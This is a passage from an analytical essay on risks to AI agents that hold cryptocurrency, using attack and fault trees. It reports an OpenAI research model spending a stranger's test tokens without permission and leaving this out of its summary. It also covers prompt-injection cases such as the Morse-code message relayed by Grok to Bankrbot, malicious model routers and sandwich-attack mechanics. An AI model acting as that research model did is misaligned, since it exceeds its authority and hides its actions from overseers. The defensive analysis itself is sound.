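| An email extracted a key file from an OpenClaw agent | Early 2026 | Unknown | Key theft | Yes, but the email might still have triggered a signature |
| A public reply by the assistant Grok triggered a transfer by the trading service Bankr | May 2026 | $175,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Injection | No |
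| An attacker gained access to 14 Bankr wallets | May 2026 | At least $150,000 | Disputed | Only if the attacker stole the keys |
| An OpenAI research model spent test tokens from a stranger's wallet | June 2026 | Tokens with no market value | Key theft for the owner, outside the tree for the operator | No |
| A service that relays requests to models emptied a wallet planted by researchers | Published April 2026 | Under $50 | Key theft | Yes |

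### The AIXBT dashboard

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency on X. In March 2025 its wallet sent an attacker 55.5 ETH, which Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* values at about $100,000. The agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending" the money, which sounds like prompt injection. A member of the AIXBT team contradicted this, saying that the attacker had gained access to a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies there, which led to the transfer.

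The team's version is more credible than the agent's because the team could examine its own systems, and the agent gave the loss as only 30 ETH. The theft therefore belongs under environment compromise, at the leaf for taking over the dashboard. As in prompt injection, the agent acted on text the attacker had written, but someone with a working login doesn't need to find wording that gets past the model's defences. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a review by the makers of a tool that scans agents' instructions for weaknesses, argues that calling the theft prompt injection obscures the need to protect the login.

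Hardening the key would not have helped, because the attacker used the agent's own ability to request signatures. A spending cap or a list of approved recipients might have helped, but only if the attacker couldn't change it from the same dashboard.

### Keys that software could read

The OpenClaw leak that Sambrook and Sovio cite is the best argument for hardening. It counts as key theft even though it began with an injected email, and a keystore would have prevented it.

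A similar loss in November 2024 involved no injection. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), a study of malicious web addresses in code written by language models, describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a script to trade on the Solana blockchain. The script sent the wallet's private key to a malicious web service, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

ChatGPT did not control that wallet, so this was not a theft from an agent that holds funds. However, an agent that writes and runs its own code could make the same mistake without a person seeing the script. Keeping the key where software can't read it prevents this, whether the bad code comes from an attacker or from the model.

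### Grok, Bankr and a message in Morse code

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by sending plain-language messages to an AI agent called Bankrbot. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's assistant, which answers questions publicly on X.

In early May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code for Grok to decode. The decoded text was an instruction for Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. Grok posted it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried out the transfer. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* values the tokens at about $175,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian-language report, gives about $200,000. It also quotes Bankr's developer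 as saying 80% of the money came back, though other coverage reported a full return.

This attack combined injection with a confused deputy. Decoding a message was harmless in itself, but Bankrbot treated Grok's output as an order from the wallet's owner. Keeping the key in hardware would not have helped, because Bankrbot requested the signature through its normal process. A spending cap or a list of approved recipients would have limited or prevented the loss.

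Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights on Bankr. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* says the attacker sent the token to the wallet, whereas The Insider reports that the attacker found it already there. If the first account is right, an outsider could loosen the wallet's policy by sending it a token. The tree would then need another leaf in addition to the policy leaf, "the attacker changes what the policy permits", and a defender should make sure that permissions never depend on anything a stranger can put into the wallet.

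Bankr had blocked commands from Grok before. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* dates that block to March 2025, after an earlier theft of about $330,000 from the same wallet, and concludes that the membership token bypassed it. The Insider's simpler explanation is that Bankr had not carried the block over into the latest version of its agent. A defender would respond differently to each explanation, because testing old protections after every update would catch a missing block but would not fix a rule that gives token holders too much authority.

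### Fourteen wallets and three possible causes

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to reimburse the victims. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts the losses at $150,000, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) at at least $170,000. Three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

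The best-known explanation is injection. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the breach to the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, credits this explanation to a reply from Bankrbot's own account. The bot may have generated a plausible answer when asked what had happened. AIXBT's account had also blamed trickery before its team blamed the dashboard. An agent's statement about a theft is poor evidence of the cause unless the agent can consult the relevant records, and even then someone should check those records.

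There are also reasons to doubt the injection explanation. Bankr ties each wallet to one X account, so a command in Grok's reply should reach only Grok's wallet. The attacker would have needed another flaw to empty 14 others. Bankr had also restored its block on Grok's replies after the theft earlier that month, so the block would have had to fail again.

One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested to him that the attacker had obtained the private keys. Bankr told victims to use a clean device to create new wallets with new recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which software can calculate a wallet's keys. That advice fits key theft, but a careful company would also give it before knowing the cause.

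Environment compromise is a third possibility. An attacker who controlled part of Bankr's servers might have requested signatures without copying a key or logging into anyone's account. All three explanations would leave valid signatures on the blockchain, so an analyst can't tell from the transactions alone which one is correct. Hardening the key would have made it more difficult to steal, but would have done little against the other two attacks. Until Bankr publishes evidence from its own systems, an analyst shouldn't count this incident towards any one branch of the attack tree.

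### A research model and a stranger's wallet

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had spent test tokens from another wallet without authorization, with no outside attacker involved. On 26 June, during training, the model's task was to update a cryptocurrency trading program and make its smart contracts work on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network where deploying contracts requires a fee in test tokens. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model could choose how to complete the task, but it had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from wallets it might find.

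After failing to get free test tokens, the model wrote a script that calculated wallet addresses from recovery phrases that developers commonly use in examples. It checked 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens, and signed a transaction with that wallet's key. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) adds that the wallet paid only the network fees and that no tokens went to another wallet.

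Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning from OpenAI's report. The reasoning includes a question about whether using publicly known keys was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and had no value. The model's final summary didn't mention the wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September during an audit of earlier runs.

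In the wallet owner's attack tree, this was key theft, because someone had the key and used it without permission, whether that was a person or a model. Moving the key into a keystore would not have helped, because anyone could derive it again from the public phrase. The owner would have needed a new, secret phrase. However, nobody has identified the owner, and a developer who uses a published phrase may not mind if others spend the test tokens.

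OpenAI operated the model and so was its principal. None of OpenAI's money moved, so the incident doesn't appear anywhere on a tree whose root is "funds move against the principal's interest". Nor was it an authorised-but-harmful operation, since the model had no authority to spend from that wallet. An operator who worries about this kind of harm needs a second tree:

- The agent spends someone else's money (AND)
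  - The agent finds a usable key
  - The agent uses it without permission
  - The transaction reaches the blockchain

Protecting the operator's own key or capping payments from the operator's wallet affects none of these leaves. The last leaf is probably the easiest to block. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards to keep models off the live internet in similar tasks, along with an alert for security staff if a model gets access. A trading agent needs some network access, so its operator would instead have to route every transaction through a policy engine that rejects unfamiliar wallets.

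The model justified spending the tokens partly by their lack of value, so the incident doesn't support the suggestion in Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* that it would have taken real money on Ethereum's main network. OpenAI concludes more cautiously that a model can act on its own judgement about likely harm rather than on the owner's permission. That could be dangerous with real money too, since a model may misjudge whether a wallet is abandoned.

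### What 428 routers did

An agent may reach its model through a router, a service that relays requests to model providers and returns their answers. The router can read the whole exchange and alter answers before the agent receives them. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. In the wallet's attack tree, altering answers this way counts as tampering with the connection between the agent and its model.

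Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online sellers and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study, they opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, and executed every tool call it returned while watching for suspicious activity. They also let planted credentials pass through the routers and checked whether anyone used them.

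| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to include malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Made such changes only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Use of a planted Amazon cloud credential followed | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from a planted Ethereum wallet followed | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with triggers are among the nine that injected code, and a short test would have missed the injected code in both. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only into certain programming projects, and only when the user had turned off approval prompts.

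Some press accounts give a different total. Risky Bulletin reports 28 malicious routers, apparently by adding 9, 2 and 17, which counts the two routers with triggers twice. The groups of 9 and 17 may also overlap. All 17 are free and one of the 9 is paid, so between 18 and 27 different routers showed at least one of these behaviours, or 4% to 6% of the sample.

The measured rate of code injection can't be used directly in the wallet's attack tree. The rate is 2% for free routers, with a 95% interval of 1% to 4%. For paid routers it is 3.6%, but that is one case in 28, so the interval is about 0.6% to 18%. These intervals also assume a random sample, and *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the researchers drew their routers from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. The rate doesn't apply to an agent that connects directly to a model provider, because it doesn't use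 these routers.

The credential figures also don't show where each theft happened. A router may pass requests to a second router, and the user can't see the rest of the chain, so when someone used a planted credential, the thief could have been at any point along it. The same applies to the emptied wallet, which held less than $50.

One stolen balance may understate how many routers copied a wallet key. *Conning the Crypto Conman (2024)* describes researchers who put $1.26 into each of 100 wallets and gave the keys to scammers who had asked for them. The scammers emptied only 35. A thief might ignore a planted wallet because the balance is small, or keep the key, hoping the balance will grow.

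Hardened key management would keep the signing key out of the traffic, so a router couldn't copy it. A router could still change the recipient in a payment request, but a policy engine with a list of approved recipients would reject a payment to any other address.

Human approval could also catch such a change, but many people turn it off. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues ran decoy routers with weak security and observed 440 coding sessions that reached them. In 401 of these sessions, the agent could execute tool calls without asking. These were coding agents, but people would have just as little chance to notice an altered request when an agent makes payments without approval.

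Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their answers so that an agent can detect changes, but they found no major provider that did so. Signed answers would not prevent a router from reading secrets. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead put the part of the router that handles messages into an enclave, which the user's software checks before sending anything. In tests, this blocked all four types of attack from the router study and added about six milliseconds per request. The design assumes that nobody attacks the enclave physically.

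### Theft through compromised keys

Thefts from AI agents are a small part of all cryptocurrency theft. Sandmark's *Crypto Hack Losses Ease in May* (2026) counted about $81.3 million in losses across at least 39 incidents in May 2026, the month of both Bankr incidents. Estimates of the combined Bankr losses range from about $325,000 to $640,000, less than 1% of that total. Sandmark calls private keys the weakest link and attributes the losses more to poor operational security than to faulty code.

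The exact share of losses due to compromised keys is hard to calculate even for this one month. BlockSec (2026) reports that an attacker obtained an administrator's key at Echo Protocol and created tokens with a nominal value of $76.7 million. The security firm CertiK put losses from all thefts in May at only $68.3 million. Sandmark's total is higher, but it can't include both Echo's nominal loss and the $10.7 million that THORChain lost through a reconstructed key, because they add up to $87.4 million. Both totals must therefore use a lower value for Echo, omit it, or treat some other large loss differently. Stolen keys might account for most of the month's losses or a much smaller part, depending on how we value tokens that an attacker creates and may not be able to sell.

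THORChain had split its key among a group of computers that signed transactions together. Nominis' *Monthly Report* (2026) explains that an attacker joined the group and received pieces of the key through a flaw in the signing method. The attacker eventually reconstructed the whole key and signed withdrawals alone. Halborn (2026) reports that the attacker's computer behaved normally for two days before the attack. A thief can therefore defeat a split key through a flaw in the signing method, without breaking into several hosts.

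Stored keys attract thieves even when each wallet holds little money. LootBot, an automated trading bot not described as an AI agent, kept its users' encrypted keys on its servers. In September 2026, someone emptied 2,442 Ethereum wallets, most apparently created by LootBot. The median loss was about $26, according to Bitquery's *LootBot hack*, but the thief collected 259 ETH in total, including money that seems to have come from other blockchains.

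Bitquery infers that the thief held the keys, since ordinary ETH can leave a wallet only with a signature from its key. This is a reasonable inference for LootBot, which stored the keys. In general, though, a thief who controlled a server that signs on request could produce the same transactions without holding the keys.

Categories in theft statistics can hide differences between kinds of attack. Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* links the theft from the trading platform Drift to attackers who spend months befriending people with privileged access. Bitcoinist puts that theft at $280 million, so classifying it as key compromise, deception or insider access could greatly change each category's share of annual losses. If attackers deceive authorised people into signing harmful transactions, the theft resembles injection more than copying a key.

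These statistics show that key theft remains profitable where keys control large sums or many wallets, and that a principal should still estimate the risk after hardening the key. They don't establish that key theft is the main threat to agents.

### What incident counts leave out

The agent incidents are too few to rank the branches reliably. Even if none of the four incidents (AIXBT, the two thefts from Grok's wallet and the breach of the 14 Bankr wallets) was key theft, key theft could still make up as much as 53% of such incidents. At that rate, four independent incidents would all be something other than key theft about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four were probably not independent either, since three of them involved Bankr.

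The size of a loss can be uncertain because it depends on how the loss is measured. The agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger far more tokens than he had asked for. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* values them at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and about $441,000 in the following days, after the token's price had risen. The recipient made only about $40,000, because few people were buying the token when he sold. An analyst estimating expected loss should use what the principal lost, while an attacker deciding whether to try would care about the $40,000.

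Most of the information comes from victims and the companies involved, who may not know the cause or may prefer one explanation. For example, customers might forgive a stolen password more easily than an agent that anyone can mislead. Explanations also appear quickly. Xian's post about the 14 Bankr wallets is dated one day after Bankr's announcement, and later articles repeated the post's explanation.

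Publicity also affects the sample. AIXBT, Grok and Lobstar Wilde all posted on X, where attackers could easily reach them and onlookers could see what happened. A shopping agent that pays $25 for a worthless subscription may leave no public trace, so published incidents probably understate small losses. Voluntary disclosures have a similar limitation. OpenAI's public list of misbehaving models had 19 entries by mid-October 2026, but the company said an earlier group of cases didn't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

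Freysa, a game played in November 2024, is a rare case in which the number of attempts is public. Players paid to try to persuade an AI agent to release a prize fund that it was instructed never to transfer. According to *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, 195 players made 482 attempts, and the last one won about $47,000. That is a success rate of about 0.2%, but the figure isn't reliable because the game ended at the first success. The game does show that an agent can resist hundreds of attempts and still lose everything if no software outside the model enforces the rule.

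Nobody has published how many agents in ordinary use hold funds or how those agents store their keys. Without this information, even a complete list of incidents could mislead. Suppose 10,000 agents hold funds and 1,000 of them have readable keys. In one year, attackers steal 20 of the readable keys and succeed with injection against 60 agents, spread evenly across all 10,000. The list would show three times as many injections as key thefts. But an agent with a readable key would have a 2% chance of having it stolen and a 0.6% chance of being compromised by injection, so its owner should harden the key first.

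## Authorised transactions that cause harm

An owner who has secured the key and the host and stopped every injection can still lose money, because the agent may make a harmful transaction that its permissions allow. It may make a mistake, such as sending the wrong amount, or trade at a price that someone has manipulated. Another party may also exploit the predictable way it trades or negotiates.

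Unlike injection, these failures can occur even when an agent obeys only its principal. Such an agent could still misread a balance, buy at a rigged price or accept a poor offer.

### Mistakes

Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 gift shows how an agent can get an amount wrong. Its developer, pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent had a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens named after it and giving them to strangers who begged for money. After an overlong tool name crashed its session, the developer started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned the habit but did not learn that it already owned about 5% of all the tokens, a present from their creator. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them to a stranger.

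HodlFM (2026) also mentions a theory that the agent misplaced a decimal point. The developer's account is more convincing because he had the agent's records, though he was also explaining his own mistake. The stranger had invented a sick uncle to get about $320, but that lie doesn't explain why the agent sent more than that.

The developer had deposited only $50,000 in the wallet, so the deposit did not indicate how much could be lost. A dollar spending cap would have stopped the transfer only if the policy engine could price a token that was a few days old.

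Some mistakes look too reasonable for any spending cap to prevent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees, and one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Trading agents also misunderstand the rules of their market. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded users' real ETH. In tests before the launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the agents had made up. Better prompts reduced this to 3%. A follow-up from the same group, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), reports that agents in the live event still made things up in 13.3% of trades, falling to 6.1% over three weeks. The percentages have different denominators,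 but they suggest that the fix worked less well than the tests indicated.

The agents in this event could only use the ETH to buy 12 listed tokens and sell them again. They could not withdraw money or change their own settings. Even with this limited authority, the median wallet ended with 0.492 times its starting value, and only 16.2% made a profit. Most of this probably isn't harm in the sense used for the wallet's tree, because the owners had chosen to gamble on tokens that might become worthless. The median also overstates the total loss. Owners withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, so either the larger wallets did better or much of the money was never traded.

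### Negotiating with another agent

An agent that bargains predictably can lose money to an honest-looking counterparty. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate with one another in simulated sales of 50 products, including cars and houses, with five different budgets. The worst buyer exceeded its budget in 11.76% of cases, which a policy engine could easily prevent. But some buyers also paid more than the list price while staying within a generous budget, often after the seller asked how much they could spend and they told it.

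The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this is arithmetic, since a buyer that respects a very low budget can only accept a large discount. Still, a model that can see its spending limit may end up paying that amount. It would be safer to enforce the limit in the policy engine and give the model a lower target.

Weaker models also got worse deals. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid roughly 2% more and weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average. All these models are now outdated, and the comparison uses only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

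Project Deal found a similar gap between two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Anthropic ran the same market four times with agents for 69 employees, but carried out the deals from only one run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in that run used Opus, so the comparison comes largely from deals that were never carried out. Anthropic charges more for Opus, which gives it an interest in this result, but it assigned the models at random in the two runs that used both, which makes the result more credible.

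The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. People who can't tell that their agent got a bad deal won't report it.

Agents can reach agreement often and still bargain badly for their principals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents in simulated supply-chain negotiations agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available joint gain, but one side could still have received most of that gain. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitable biases persist in frontier models, so switching to a better model may reduce the problem without removing it.

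### One trade with and without a slippage limit

Sandwich attacks exploit an agent's order rather than its bargaining. Algithami explains that pending blockchain transactions are public, so an attacker can see an order and trade around it without breaking any rule. The attacker buys just before the agent does, which raises the price the agent pays, and sells just after.

Suppose a trading pool holds 100,000 USDC and 100,000 units of a token. A common type of pool sets prices by keeping the product of its two balances constant, here at 10 billion. The agent spends 2,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, it receives

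100,000 − 10,000,000,000 / 102,000 ≈ 1,961 tokens.

If an attacker first spends 20,000 USDC, the agent gets only 1,366 tokens for the same money. The attacker then sells and makes about $615.

A slippage limit cancels the trade if the agent would receive too little. With a limit of 1%, the agent must get at least 1,941 tokens, so the attack above would fail. The attacker can still make a smaller purchase that uses up the whole 1%:

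| | No attack | Attack without a limit | Attack with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker spends first | – | $20,000 | $509 |
| The agent spends | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The agent receives | 1,961 tokens | 1,366 tokens | 1,941 tokens |
| The attacker's profit | – | $615 | $20 |

Each of the three cases counts as $2,000 against a spending cap. The slippage limit cuts the attacker's profit by about 97%, and trading fees might well cancel out the rest.

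The limit has to be fairly tight. DX Terminal Pro's contracts allowed anything from 0.1% to 50%, and a 50% limit would let through the larger attack, in which the agent loses about 30% of its tokens. But *SoK* warns that a very tight limit makes many legitimate trades fail when prices move quickly. It also suggests sending orders privately to the companies that assemble blocks, which it says adds 50 to 200 milliseconds. That delay doesn't matter for an agent that rebalances a portfolio once a day.

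A limit based on a bad quote gives no protection. If the attacker has already raised the price when the agent requests a quote, the agent will accept the high price and allow another 1% on top. The policy engine should therefore compare the quote with a price from another source.

Bad execution can cost far more than in this example. DL News describes a real swap in which a trader, apparently not using an AI agent, lost about $50 million without being hacked. Titan, which assembled the block, collected some $35 million in tips, and arbitrage bots made about $13 million.

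### Manipulated price feeds

An attacker can use the same pool to mislead an agent that trades elsewhere. The attacker's $20,000 purchase raises the token's price in the pool from $1.00 to $1.44. If the agent takes its prices from this pool, an offer of tokens at $1.40 looks like a bargain. The agent might spend $2,000 on about 1,430 tokens, which will be worth about $1,430 once the attacker sells and the price returns to $1.00. The feed correctly reports the pool's price, and the agent receives no instruction to buy.

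Averaging prices over time or across several markets makes this attack more expensive, because the attacker has to keep the price high for longer while other people sell at it. Averaging doesn't help if the software that supplies the price is faulty. Protos' *Inside DeFi 008* mentions a $1.8 million loss at the lending platform Moonwell involving a "vibe-coded" price feed, meaning one with code written by an AI model.

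An attacker may be able to cause harmful trades just by manipulating what an agent notices. DXAP, the trading system that succeeded DX Terminal Pro, shows its agents a short list that includes the three assets with the largest recent gains. Barton and colleagues found that agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list leaves out. An attacker who pushed an asset from fourth place to third could expect more agents to buy it, and could then sell to them. The agents traded mostly simulated money, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could profit this way.

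### Many agents and one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three language models each managed 300 shares in a company. When they saw an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, two of them sold in every case and the third, GPT-5.6 Luna, sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

The fake headline is a borderline case between injection and an authorised but harmful operation. As in an injection, an attacker has written text to make the agent act. But the text is a false claim, not an instruction, and selling on bad news is part of the agent's job. Different bad news also led to sales, which suggests that the models were reacting to the headline's claim rather than its exact wording. The headline therefore belongs with the authorised operations, like the false product claims in the AP2 tests.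 If it had also included "all trading agents must sell now", the sale alone would not show whether the agent had believed the claim or obeyed the order.

Models can seem better at spotting false news than they are. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when it saw a famous hoax from 2013 that named Barack Obama, and it recognised the hoax in many of its replies. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%.

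Wang and Saxena then used these responses in a simulated market. The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the price fell by almost 10% on average before recovering. The agents' investors lost 5.2% of their holdings. Every agent was selling shares it had permission to sell, and all the orders arrived within about four minutes.

Some agents also made crashes worse without any attacker. With 400 agents using DeepSeek's responses, a crash that would otherwise have reached 9.2% reached 17.3%. Agents using Luna's responses didn't deepen the crash, because Luna didn't sell on price changes alone. The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market, and this market resembled that of a thinly traded stock.

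Agents also appear to herd when trading real funds. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. These agents all used the same model and had only 12 tokens to choose from, so a more varied group would probably act less alike. But Wang and Saxena's result suggests that using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent herding, since all three models sold on the headline.

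### Why a spending cap may not bound the loss

In the worked tree, the loss is at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until someone stops the payments. That limit holds only if the cap counts everything the agent puts at risk, and it often does not.

Token approvals are the simplest exception. Before an agent trades on a blockchain exchange, its wallet usually has to let the exchange's contract withdraw the token. Suppose an agent with $100,000 in USDC approves an unlimited amount and then swaps $20. A cap that counts transfers records $20, but the contract can withdraw the rest of the balance, and any later deposit, until someone revokes the approval. If the contract has a flaw, a thief may be able to do the same. The policy engine should count the full approved amount, as it should for the permit in the coffee example.

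Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, can put more than the deposit at risk. With a deposit of $2,000 and leverage of five, an agent controls a position of $10,000, so a 20% fall wipes out the deposit. Exchanges try to liquidate, or close, the position before then, but the price can fall too quickly. Molly White's newsletter describes a crash in which the median cryptocurrency token fell about 54%. If the exchange couldn't sell until the price had fallen that far, the position would lose $5,400, or $3,400 more than the deposit. Some exchanges take the excess from the rest of the trader's account, while others limit the loss to the deposit for that position.

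DXAP isolates the deposit for each position, but liquidations were still costly. They made up 3.2% of 6,400 closed positions and 74% of the gross losses. Most of the money was simulated, and the simulation closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have. Agents chose a median leverage of 5x in both calm and volatile markets. Before trading, some agents stated how far the price could fall without triggering liquidation, but this didn't make them more careful. Their positions were liquidated more often, at 5.8% against 1.2%, perhaps because agents tended to mention it before riskier trades. A limit on leverage in the trading software would be more reliable than asking the model to think about the danger.

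Small losses on permitted trades also add up. Every swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that repeatedly swapped its whole balance would lose half of it after about 30 swaps, even if prices never moved. Many caps don't count swaps because the money stays in the wallet, and a cap that counted them in full would soon stop a trading agent from trading. A limit on total losses, like Ghosh's session budget, would work better.

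A cap on one wallet doesn't limit what other wallets do. *SoK* notes that a herd of agents can cause a crash even when each one acts within its authority. For a similar reason, *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) argues that overseers need to connect agents' messages, requests and market prices over time, instead of judging each request separately.

### Attack trees or fault trees

Attack trees suit part of this branch well. A sandwich attacker has a goal, costs and an expected profit. To succeed, the attacker must see the order in time, have enough money to move the price, and find an order with a loose slippage limit. These are leaves under an AND node, and the defender can remove the last one by tightening the limit.

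There is also a good reason to keep mistakes in the same tree, because they share defences with attacks. Suppose a quarter of the losses in the authorised-but-harmful branch got around the cap through an approval and emptied the worked example's wallet. The expected loss would rise from $240 a year to

0.04 × (0.25 × $100,000 + 0.75 × $6,000) = $1,180.

If the same were true of injection, its expected loss would rise from $450 to about $2,210. An analyst who studied mistakes separately might see only the first increase and underestimate the value of counting approvals.

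But a mistake has no attacker, so it responds differently to defences. An attacker who meets a new limit looks for a payment that it allows, while a mistake doesn't look for anything. A fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it, is a more natural way to describe Lobstar Wilde's gift:

- The agent gives away far more than it intended (AND)
  - The agent loses its record of what the wallet holds
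  - The agent mistakes the whole balance for its latest purchase
  - No limit blocks the transfer

The numbers for these leaves come from ordinary use. If the agent lost its record ten times a year, made this mistake after 1% of those losses, and its limit failed to block one in ten of the resulting transfers, the expected number of bad gifts would be 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year. An engineer could estimate the first two figures by restarting the agent many times in a test, without guessing who might attack it.

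The two kinds of tree use the same AND and OR rules, so an analyst can put the result of a fault tree into an attack tree as a single leaf. MATRA similarly has an attack tree for its mistaken database update. Combining the two kinds of tree also helps when the same failure could be accidental or deliberate. In tests on historical stock prices, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that a small disturbance in one component, such as the portfolio records, could lead an agent to put too much money into a few stocks. An attacker or an ordinary bug could cause that disturbance. The analyst would give each cause its own leaf under an OR node, with both leading to the same loss.

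Neither attack trees nor fault trees describe herd selling well. Any large enough group of agents can cause a crash, so no particular agent is necessary. A fault tree can include a node that requires, say, any 200 of 400 agents to sell, but the usual calculation treats their decisions as independent. In a crash, each sale lowers the price and makes other agents more likely to sell. An ordinary tree can't represent this feedback because it has no loops.

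Hazard analysis is better suited to this kind of harm. In one version, system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and identifies when a control action would be dangerous because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or lasts too long. For the simulated crash, the analyst would ask when the exchange should pause trading. Wang and Saxena found that a pause modelled on the American rule never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because four minutes of selling also lowered the average price the rule uses for comparison.

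The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that agents should have stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Barton and colleagues calculated that adding an automatic stop and a profit target would have improved DXAP's results by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. But they assumed that the agents' own sales didn't affect the price. When Wang and Saxena gave stop-losses to all the agents in their simulated market, 400 of 450 shocks turned into price falls of more than half, as each sale set off others. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a loss, without selling its shares, avoided this.

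Hazard analysis doesn't produce a probability that an analyst can compare with the risk of injection. For a single wallet, the analyst can still include a market crash as a leaf and use simulations to estimate the loss. An operator of thousands of similar agents needs to analyse them as a group, because their combined orders could cause the crash.
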